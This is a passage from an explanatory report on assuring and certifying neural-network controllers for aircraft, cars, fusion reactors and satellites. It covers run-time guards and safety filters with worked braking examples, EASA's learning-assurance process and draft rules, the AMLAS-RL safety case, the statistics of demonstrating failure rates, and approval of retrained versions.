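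Machine-learning software has had much fuller control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force flies with the military research agency DARPA. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights in total from December 2022 to September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) describes two weeks of flights against a piloted F-16. It also reports that earlier versions of the software had beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulation, before they were trained to follow safety rules, including limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

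According to Edwards Air Force Base, high risk and a lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of such aircraft. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the software, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. DARPA also says that the software broke no training rules, as reported in Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) had reported no major issues but some differences from simulation. The outcomes of the dogfights are classified, and these accounts don't record how often the software came close to a limit.

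In 2022, Degrave and colleagues reported experiments in which a neural network directly controlled the plasma in TCV, a fusion research reactor in Lausanne that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network, which commanded all 19 control coils 10,000 times per second. The plasma in TCV lasts only a few seconds, so even a fully successful experiment adds very little operating time.

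Other applications haven't reached service. The Alan Turing Institute's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a network that recommends turns and altitude changes in BluebirdDT, a simulation of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The paper also discusses a hypothetical live trial in which a human controller would still decide on every instruction to pilots.

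Cars provide far more operating experience. Tesla described version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in 2024, as a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after reports that cars using the software had driven through red lights or in the wrong direction.

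### How a run-time guard works

A run-time guard lets engineers use a network without trusting each of its commands. Many guards work as follows:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the plant to calculate the state that this command would produce.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the plant safe from that state.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the guard either switches to the trusted controller or changes the command just enough to pass the check.

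If the model is right and the plant starts in a state from which the trusted controller can keep it safe, the plant never leaves such states.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stopped lorry 50 metres ahead. The trusted controller brakes fully, which slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, so from a speed v it needs v²/12 metres to stop. The network issues a command every half second, and because of a fault, each command is for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

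| | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance before the command | 20 m/s, 50 m | 21 m/s, 39.75 m |
| Speed and distance if it goes through | 21 m/s, 39.75 m | 22 m/s, 29 m |
| Distance needed to stop from there | 36.75 m | 40.33 m |
| Guard's decision | Allow | Reject |

A guard that switches to full braking at this point stops the car 3 metres short of the lorry. A guard that makes the smallest possible correction replaces the second command with braking at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which passes the check but uses up the whole margin. Only full braking can then prevent a collision, and the car stops just as it reaches the lorry. Such a guard needs a buffer for errors in the measurements and the model.

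The trusted controller in this example only prevents a collision. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish such recovery systems from backups that can also complete the mission, such as a simpler autopilot. In their view, guards that switch controllers are generally more cautious than guards that correct commands, and guards that correct commands can also enforce many limits at once.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, describe the usual mathematical form of a correcting guard, called a safety filter. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. At every moment, the filter picks the command closest to the network's for which

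rate of change of h ≥ −ω·h

where ω is a positive number. If h is a margin in metres and ω is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. A margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. A small ω makes the filter intervene while the plant is still far from danger, whereas a large ω allows a faster approach.

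Engineers often set ω by hand and keep it fixed, which Zhao and colleagues say can make the filter overcautious. Frequent corrections can also make the network control the plant worse. Zhao's team therefore trained the controller and the equivalent of ω together, and built the limit into the final step of the network's calculation. In a simple simulated task, this controller met every limit at a lower cost than a separate filter with a fixed ω, while an ordinary network sometimes broke the limits.

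The limit doesn't depend on what the rest of the network has learned, so retraining doesn't necessarily invalidate it. But h has to be correct, and in every state at least one command within the motor's limits must satisfy the condition. Zhao and colleagues assume a suitable h from the start, but finding one for a complicated plant is often the hardest part.

### A learned command inside a sliding-mode law

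A guard can also add its own correction to the network's command. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) recover a simulated F-18 from a spin this way. Their network moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The guard is a sliding-mode law, which combines an error, its rate of change and its accumulated total into one number, s, and pushes s towards zero. Part of this push, ε, has the same strength however small s becomes.

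command = network's command + ζ·sliding-mode correction

The factor ζ sets how much authority the correction has. The proof of stability requires

ζ·ε > largest effect of the network's error + largest effect of outside disturbances

If the network's error can contribute at most 0.3 and gusts at most 0.1, then with ζ = 1, ε must be more than 0.4 in the same units. Choosing ε requires knowing how large the network's error can be, but not why it occurs. Sayyed and Sinha derive a limit on the error from the largest command the network can issue and an assumed limit on the ideal command.

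In the simulations, however, ζ is 1 only when one of three angles is more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) off target, and it returns to zero when the error is small enough. When ζ is zero, the left side of the condition is also zero, so the condition can't hold and the proof doesn't cover the network's behaviour near the target. Sayyed and Sinha argue that the network's errors stay small there, but they base this on observation. The proof also places no limit on the correction, but the rudder can't move more than 30 degrees, so a real aircraft may be unable to make the correction that the proof requires.

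In 1,000 simulated runs from random starting conditions, the combined controller brought the aircraft to a target angle of attack of 20 degrees with an average error of about 0.2 degrees. In the simulated spin test, it recovered almost as quickly as the network alone and moved the control surfaces much more smoothly. The sliding-mode law alone took about 8 to 10 seconds longer. These results come from a single trained network, and the 1,000 runs varied the starting conditions but not the model of the aircraft.

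### Storing the network's mistakes

If engineers already know the right command for every state that matters, they can correct a network without predicting what the plant will do next. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to two simplified collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. For each system, an existing table gives the best advice at every point on a grid of states.

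They trained small networks to reproduce the tables, ran them at every grid point, and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the program checks this list of corrections first and runs the network only if the state isn't on it. The turning system has about 2.15 million grid points, and its networks were right at 99.65 per cent of them, which leaves about 7,500 corrections. The climbing system has 36.5 million points and needs about 810,000 corrections.

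This safety net gives the same advice as the table at every grid point, however poor the networks are. A worse network only makes the list of corrections longer, so nobody needs to understand the weights. Between grid points, the program uses the advice for the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables blend the values of neighbouring points. The safety net also reproduces any mistake in the table, such as advice that comes too late to avoid a collision.

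The networks were meant to save memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their two systems, which take about 5 and 223 megabytes, with an ACAS Xu table that needs at least 4 gigabytes, even though it keeps only about one in 180 of the original entries. But that table covers far more states than their systems do. A plain list of the best advice for their own grids, with one byte per point, would take only about 2 and 35 megabytes, and an auditor could check it entry by entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list of corrections would reduce the larger system to about 20 megabytes. Networks may save more memory on the real systems, which have up to 10,000 times as many states, but they didn't test this.

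### Whether a guard makes understanding unnecessary

The braking guard works without access to the network's weights, which is the best argument for guards. But engineers have to understand the plant well enough to know which states are safe and whether the fallback will work.

If the road is wet, full braking may slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. In the example, the car would then hit the lorry at about 11 metres per second (40 kilometres per hour), even though the guard worked as designed. Engineers could program the guard to always assume a wet road. At 20 metres per second, it would then apply full braking 50 metres before the lorry, although a car on a dry road needs only about 33. The guard would be safer but would intervene much more often.

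Both versions assume that the car has detected the lorry. If the guard uses the same camera data as the network, one missed obstacle can make both fail. A guard, like a proof, covers only the requirements that engineers have written down.

The right fallback also depends on the system being controlled. InnoCube can switch off its controller and drift, but an aircraft in a spin needs a backup that can recover it. A human backup has to stay alert, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that people who mainly monitor automation gradually lose track of the situation, which makes it harder for them to step in quickly. Explanations from the software may help, but reading them takes attention away from the traffic.

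A guard can also interfere with the network. InnoCube's first network was trained without a limit on turning rate, so a large manoeuvre could have triggered the Safety Cage. Djebko and colleagues retrained it with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. Raguse and colleagues had to prevent a similar conflict between their aircraft's network and its safety filter.

Even with a good guard, safety depends on how often the network makes dangerous errors. If the network issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the guard fails to stop one in 1,000 of these commands, one gets through about once every million hours, assuming the failures are independent. If new surroundings make the network issue a dangerous command every hour, one gets through about every 1,000 hours, although the guard is as reliable as before. Engineers can measure the network's error rate without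 reading its weights, but they have to measure it again when conditions change.

Some engineers also add a watchdog meant to predict when the network will perform badly. Hobbs and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity of their network's hidden units. On data from the flight, the performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the watchdog can detect a fault in the network. The satellite turned away because the Sun was approaching the target direction, which engineers could have predicted from the orbit. Hobbs and colleagues left the results for their guards to a later paper.

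### Tracing a failure to the network

After an accident, investigators first try to find out which component failed, and with good records they can often do this without understanding the network. InnoCube's data showed that the network had commanded a torque and that the wheel hadn't responded, so the delay came from the wheel.

If a recorder has stored the exact inputs, investigators can also rerun the network to confirm that it issued the dangerous command, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. They can then change the inputs one at a time to find out which changes would have prevented the command.

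This still doesn't show where else the network would make the same mistake. An investigator who finds a wrong sign in a classical control law can work out which states it affects. With a large network, investigators have to test for similar failures or prove that none exist within a stated range.

The same difficulty applies to cars driven by end-to-end networks. A good recording could show whether the driver or the software was in control when a car ran a red light. It may not show whether the software failed to detect the light or detected it and drove on, because an end-to-end network doesn't need a separate signal for "red light". Reports of similar incidents can justify an investigation like NHTSA's, but they don't establish the cause inside the network. If the company fixes the fault by retraining, regulators also need evidence that the new version doesn't have new faults.

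### How much operation would be enough

A long enough record of safe operation could make up for not understanding a controller. If InnoCube's seven successful manoeuvres in December count as independent tests under the same conditions, they rule out a failure rate above about 35 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For 21 flights without a failure, the limit would be about 13 per cent. That calculation doesn't apply to the X-62A, because the team kept modifying it, so the flights didn't test one fixed controller. DefenseScoop reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to its flight-critical software.

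To show with 95 per cent confidence that a rare failure happens on average no more than once in a given number of hours or miles, engineers need about three times that number without a failure. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car's makers would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse, or about 470 million if there was one death. Using a slightly higher death rate, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the death-free distance.

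A million privately owned cars that each drive 30 miles a day would cover 300 million miles in ten days. For software already on sale, accumulating miles is therefore much easier than interpreting them. If drivers supervise the software, a safe record reflects both the software and the drivers. Counting the times drivers take over doesn't fully separate the two, because some interventions are unnecessary and some drivers notice mistakes too late. Most of the miles may also be on easy roads, and miles driven before a software update count only if engineers can show that they are still relevant.

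Aviation often demands much lower failure rates. An airline would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate, from operation alone, a rate below one per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

Guards can reduce testing, but only if engineers create the dangerous commands themselves. Showing that a guard misses fewer than one dangerous command in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such commands without a miss. If the network produces one every 1,000 hours, waiting for them takes three million hours, as long as demonstrating one failure per million hours directly. Engineers can instead feed the guard 3,000 dangerous commands on a test track or in a simulator. That takes far less time, but the result applies in service only if those commands resemble the ones the network will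 produce there.

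## What certifiers require and the dispute over whether understanding is needed

Aviation regulators approve equipment before it has flown enough hours to show that it is safe, so they rely heavily on evidence about how engineers built it. For conventional software, most of this evidence links requirements to code.

### Tracing requirements to code

In a process called flow-down, engineers break requirements for the whole aircraft into smaller ones until a programmer can implement each in a few lines of code. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (2026), developers must then connect the software's behaviour to these requirements and show through tests that it meets every one. They must also show that the system stays safe when equipment fails, inputs are invalid or sensor data degrade.

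DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, also requires a check from the code back to the requirements. Developers write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for. For the most dangerous functions, the tests must also exercise every outcome of every decision in the code. If all the tests pass and together run all the code, the software is unlikely to contain hidden behaviour.

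This check reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Testing the pendulum network on a single state, meaning one angle and one speed, runs every line of its generic loop, and the 128 hidden units will almost certainly produce both positive and negative results. Code coverage is then complete, even though every other state is untested.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that flow-down may not fully describe learned behaviour. In its conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) adds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

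### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA therefore wants developers to provide learning assurance, which is evidence about the data and training. This evidence applies only within an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions the network must handle. For the pendulum, the domain might include leans up to 0.3 radians, speeds up to 1 radian per second and motors that deliver at least 80 per cent of the commanded torque.

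EASA's latest draft guidance calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). An auditor can't trace a command to a rule, but can check that the command occurred in conditions the developers declared and tested. This check is much weaker than tracing, because a network can still issue a wrong command inside its domain.

EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing neural-network equipment for aircraft and so had a commercial interest in a workable route to approval. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process, which would work roughly as follows for a pendulum network that copies a table of torques:

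1. Engineers set requirements in the usual way. The rod must return to upright from every state in the domain, and to achieve this the network's torque must stay within, say, 0.2 newton-metres of the table's.
2. They collect, label and process the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. The data have to cover the domain, including rare states such as a fast fall at its edge.
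3. Before training, they decide how to measure performance, which network designs to try and how to choose between them.
4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and pick one.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set, estimate how well it will do on new states, and pass its failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
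7. They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy, and integrate it with the other components.
8. An independent check establishes whether the developers used the data correctly throughout and whether the data match the requirements.
9. Engineers verify the original requirements on the complete system.

The process diagram is shaped like a W because the work descends from requirements to training, rises to the first verification, descends again to implementation on the aircraft's computer, and rises to the final checks. The diagram for conventional development is a V because it has only one descent and one rise.

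The second descent matters because converting a network can change what it computes. The first-layer unit described at the start had weights 1.5 and −0.5 and bias −0.02. If the aircraft's computer stores numbers in steps of 1/16, it can store both weights exactly, but the bias rounds to zero, so the unit outputs 0.05 instead of the 0.03 in the worked example. Many such changes could cancel out or add up, so test results from step 5 don't automatically apply to the converted network on the aircraft.

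Step 2 is hard to audit. Working for EASA, the MLEAP consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis (2024) tested methods for judging whether data are complete and representative, using ACAS Xu as one of its test cases. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence this judgement, and no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods helped to structure an assessment but still needed careful expert analysis. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) adds that developers lack further guidance on how to define the operational design domain. Learning assurance therefore shifts the evidence that auditors must assess from code, which they have decades of practice in checking, to data, for which the methods are still immature.

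The process also suits image-recognition networks better than controllers. Cima and colleagues illustrate it with a camera system that detects other aircraft, which can be scored picture by picture. For a controller, a good score on a fixed test set doesn't show that the closed loop is stable, so any instability has to be found in step 9. In reinforcement learning, developers don't have a fixed dataset to inspect in step 2.

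### Where the rules stand

EASA's AI-specific rules are still proposals. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised learning, where training data include the right answers, and unsupervised learning, where they don't. EASA left reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, for later. A network trained to copy a planner could therefore fall within the proposal, but one that learned the same task through reinforcement learning would not.

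The proposal also covers only two of EASA's four levels of AI. At Level 0, AI processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. A network that moved an aircraft's control surfaces would probably count as Level 2 or 3, depending on the pilot's role.

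On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, guidance that prepares for later rules. EASA (2026) announced that the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stored knowledge) and Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to them. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

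Until the rules exist, EASA can set special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single project with a new feature that the normal rules don't cover. EASA reported in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers this way. Expected approval dates have slipped. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later mentioned a traffic-detection system that might be certified early in 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, and none until 2050 for systems that humans can't override.

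In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. According to Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026), leaders of the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will regularly review their work on certification and flight-deck automation. A joint group from the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, has been writing a process standard for machine learning in aviation and was scheduled to report on its work at EASA's 2025 conference. Developers and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could use such a standard, so manufacturers would not have to make two different cases for the same network.

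### Explanations for engineers, authorities and pilots

EASA requires explainability and says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It doesn't ask for a controller that an engineer can read line by line. The second issue of its concept paper (2024) divides explainability into two parts, and EASA lists limits to human comprehension among the challenges developers have to deal with.

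Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who have time and technical training. They might want to know which readings most influenced a command, whether the network depends on a sensor it should ignore, or what happened in the seconds before a failure. Cima and colleagues looked for gaps in learning assurance that explainability methods could fill. For instance, a sensitivity map that highlights the wrong sensor might lead an engineer to a flaw shared by the training data and the test set.

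Operational explainability is for the person using the system. A pilot who receives the advice "turn left" may need to know that another aircraft is approaching from behind on the right, and that the system is less reliable at this range. A list of hidden units would be useless to the pilot. The explanation has to be short, because the pilot has seconds to react, and has to help the pilot decide whether to follow the advice.

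A short explanation can still be wrong about the network. If the display always gives the nearest aircraft as the reason for the advice while the network is responding to a different one, the pilot will trust bad advice more than they would without an explanation. This is Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes afterwards, and time pressure makes it more serious in a cockpit. Explanations for investigators are easier to check, because someone can rerun the network with altered inputs.

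### What an applicant for a learned controller would argue

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of safety case because it has no dataset of right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes AMLAS-RL, which adapts AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. At each of its six stages, the applicant makes a claim and supports it with evidence. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle whose network reads 48 range measurements and sets the speed of two wheels.

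The applicant first argues that the safety requirements are right. Imrie and colleagues set three requirements for the vehicle, based partly on a hazard study. It must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. In the second stage, engineers translate these into requirements for the network. Because this network controls the whole vehicle, the vehicle's requirements apply to it unchanged. For an object detector, engineers would have to work out how many missed objects are acceptable.

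The third stage replaces the dataset with a simulator. The applicant must argue that the simulator reproduces the real physics, covers the operating conditions and supplies the same kind of readings as the real sensors. The developers also write plans for training and internal tests, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see. In the fourth stage, the developers train the network and document their choices, including the reward function. The independent team then carries out its verification plan. Finally, engineers test the network in the complete system and log the sequences of states that lead to errors.

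Imrie and colleagues' network passed every test until the independent team started the vehicle close to the obstacle. The last column shows model checking, an exact calculation on a simplified model of the vehicle built from 5,000 runs.

| | Required | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Independent tests, random starts (500 runs) | Independent tests, starts near the obstacle (250 runs) | Model checking |
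|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

They conclude that the developers should return to the third stage and revise the plans. The example is a good argument for a hidden verification plan, because random starts rarely put the vehicle in that position.

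But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A network with a true success rate of 59 per cent would still reach 60 per cent in about a quarter of 1,000-run tests, so the developers' pass proves little. Equally, a network with a true rate of 60 per cent would score 57.6 per cent or less in about a quarter of 250-run tests. The second requirement limits every mission to 20 steps, but the results are averages, and many missions could exceed the limit even with an average of 15.9. An auditor should ask for the share of missions over 20 steps, and for a margin large enough that luck can't explain a pass.

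Two errors in the paper also show why it helps auditors to have parts they can read. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle, and the formal requirements swap the codes for success and collision. The low collision rates suggest that the actual code is correct. A careful reader can find such mistakes in a line of algebra but couldn't see a similar one in the network's weights. AMLAS-RL relies on tests to reveal the effects of such a mistake and doesn't require anyone to look for it in the weights.

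### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so they don't need approval from NHTSA before selling driving software. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before sale. Under UN Regulation 156, manufacturers must also run an approved system for managing software updates, and contact the authority when an update affects something it has approved. European regulators therefore ask for more evidence before sale than American ones, who learn more from the software's record on the road.

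Medical regulators have gone furthest in accepting neural networks whose workings nobody can interpret. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which analyse medical images. The agency looks mainly at how well a device performs its stated purpose. This precedent only partly applies to controllers, because a doctor can usually review an image again before treating the patient, whereas a controller's command takes effect immediately.

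Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which covers many sectors, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions stating the system's limits and risks. This resembles operational explainability more than an engineer's understanding of the weights. In aviation, the requirement applies to developers through EASA's rules. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA's representative Waller lists Article 13 among the duties that the agency's framework has to reflect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

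### Whether anyone has to understand the network

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants aviation to exclude black-box systems from safety-critical uses. In Halldale's article, it calls systems "unsuitable" if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It argues that people must be able to examine how a system works, especially after a failure, and that calling something AI doesn't justify a lower standard. It also warns that a system at the edge of its operational design domain might stop giving answers or give a fabricated one without alerting the crew.

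ECA's demand has a strong technical basis. DO-178C's coverage check can expose behaviour that nobody asked for, and auditors have no equivalent check for a neural network's weights. Tests and proofs cover only what someone thought to check, as the moved coin in CoinRun and the pendulum's lopsided recovery showed.

Those who think tests, proofs and guards are enough can point to technologies that people used safely before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but researchers didn't discover its main mechanism until 1971. Regulators also license pilots based on exams and flight checks, without knowing how a pilot's brain chooses a command.

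Neither comparison is perfect. Drug trials can measure common side effects, but not failure rates as low as those that aviation demands for its most critical functions. Pilots differ, so one pilot's mistake doesn't mean that all the others would make it, but every copy of a network issues the same wrong command in the same state. The supporters reasonably reply that identical copies let engineers run millions of simulated tests on the exact network that will fly, which they can't do with a pilot, and that one correction can reach every aircraft.

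The Boeing 737 MAX is a stronger argument against relying on readable code. Its MCAS software was conventional code that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Engineers could read the code, but the design was dangerous, and tracing code to a requirement doesn't make the requirement safe. ECA could answer that readable code at least made the repair possible. Investigators could explain exactly what the software had done, and Boeing rewrote it to compare two sensors and limit how often it could act. Engineers could retrain a neural network after a similar accident, but they would find it much harder to show that the fault was gone from every other state.

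Much of this disagreement depends on what people need to understand. If they must understand every component, no large network can pass. If they only need to understand the argument that the aircraft is safe, a network might pass when paired with a guard that engineers can read, as long as the guard can always rescue the aircraft. ECA's statement doesn't settle this. For a network that keeps an unstable aircraft in the air, such a guard may require a second complete controller, and engineers would then have to justify including the network at all.

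EASA has so far taken a middle position. According to mefby, EASA accepts in its latest draft that developers can't check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to limit the remaining uncertainty. Under the draft, a system shown to make flying safer could also qualify with slightly less demanding assurance, but never where failure could be catastrophic. EASA told Halldale that it would initially cap how critical an AI system's function can be. These limits are sensible, but they postpone a decision on the most disputed case, a neural network that directly controls an aircraft with no simpler backup. In 2024 EASA observed that some applicants were already returning to AI based on explicit knowledge because of the high standards.

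### Approval after retraining

EASA's proposal doesn't allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. To update it, developers have to retrain it separately and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. In the W-shaped process, they return to step 2 if they need new data, or to step 4 if they only retrain, and then repeat the later steps. The requirements and the old data checks may still be valid, but test results for the old weights don't apply to the new ones.

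A lower overall error rate isn't enough to approve a new version of a controller. One of Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance systems gave the wrong advice at about 7,500 of 2.15 million grid points before correction. A retrained version with 6,500 errors would look safer, but all 6,500 could be at points where the old version was right. Pilots who had learned the old system's weaknesses would then face unfamiliar ones. An auditor should therefore compare the two versions state by state and examine the new errors separately.

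Developers can also use up a test set. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test data can invalidate the guarantees unless someone controls it carefully. The delivery vehicle shows why. Suppose every retrained version has a true success rate of 59 per cent and so has a 27 per cent chance of passing a fresh 1,000-run test. If the developers retrain five times, the chance that at least one version passes is

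1 − 0.73^5 = 0.79

Developers who try many versions of a network could easily end up with an approved one that is no better than those they rejected. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking how many versions they tried and by keeping some tests secret from them.

Repeating the whole approval for every update would be slow, and companies might put off useful corrections to avoid it. The FDA therefore lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The plan describes the changes they expect to make, the data and tests they will use each time, the results a new version must achieve, and the risks of the changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a company normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change doesn't count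 as one if the company defined it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

For the pendulum, such a plan might allow retraining for motors that deliver between 80 and 120 per cent of the commanded torque. Each new version would have to pass new hidden tests, a repeated stability proof and a comparison with the old network over the whole domain. If it failed any, the old version would stay in use. Replacing the angle sensor with a camera, or lengthening the rod, would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

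Advance permission works best for changes that engineers can describe with a few numbers. It helps little when a new environment has effects nobody foresaw, and it could fail if every planned test misses the same problem. For example, a company that had agreed to retrain CoinRun's player on more levels could have passed every planned test without anyone moving the coin. EASA requires changes to be controlled and documented, but that requirement doesn't specify how much advance permission the agency would accept for an aircraft.
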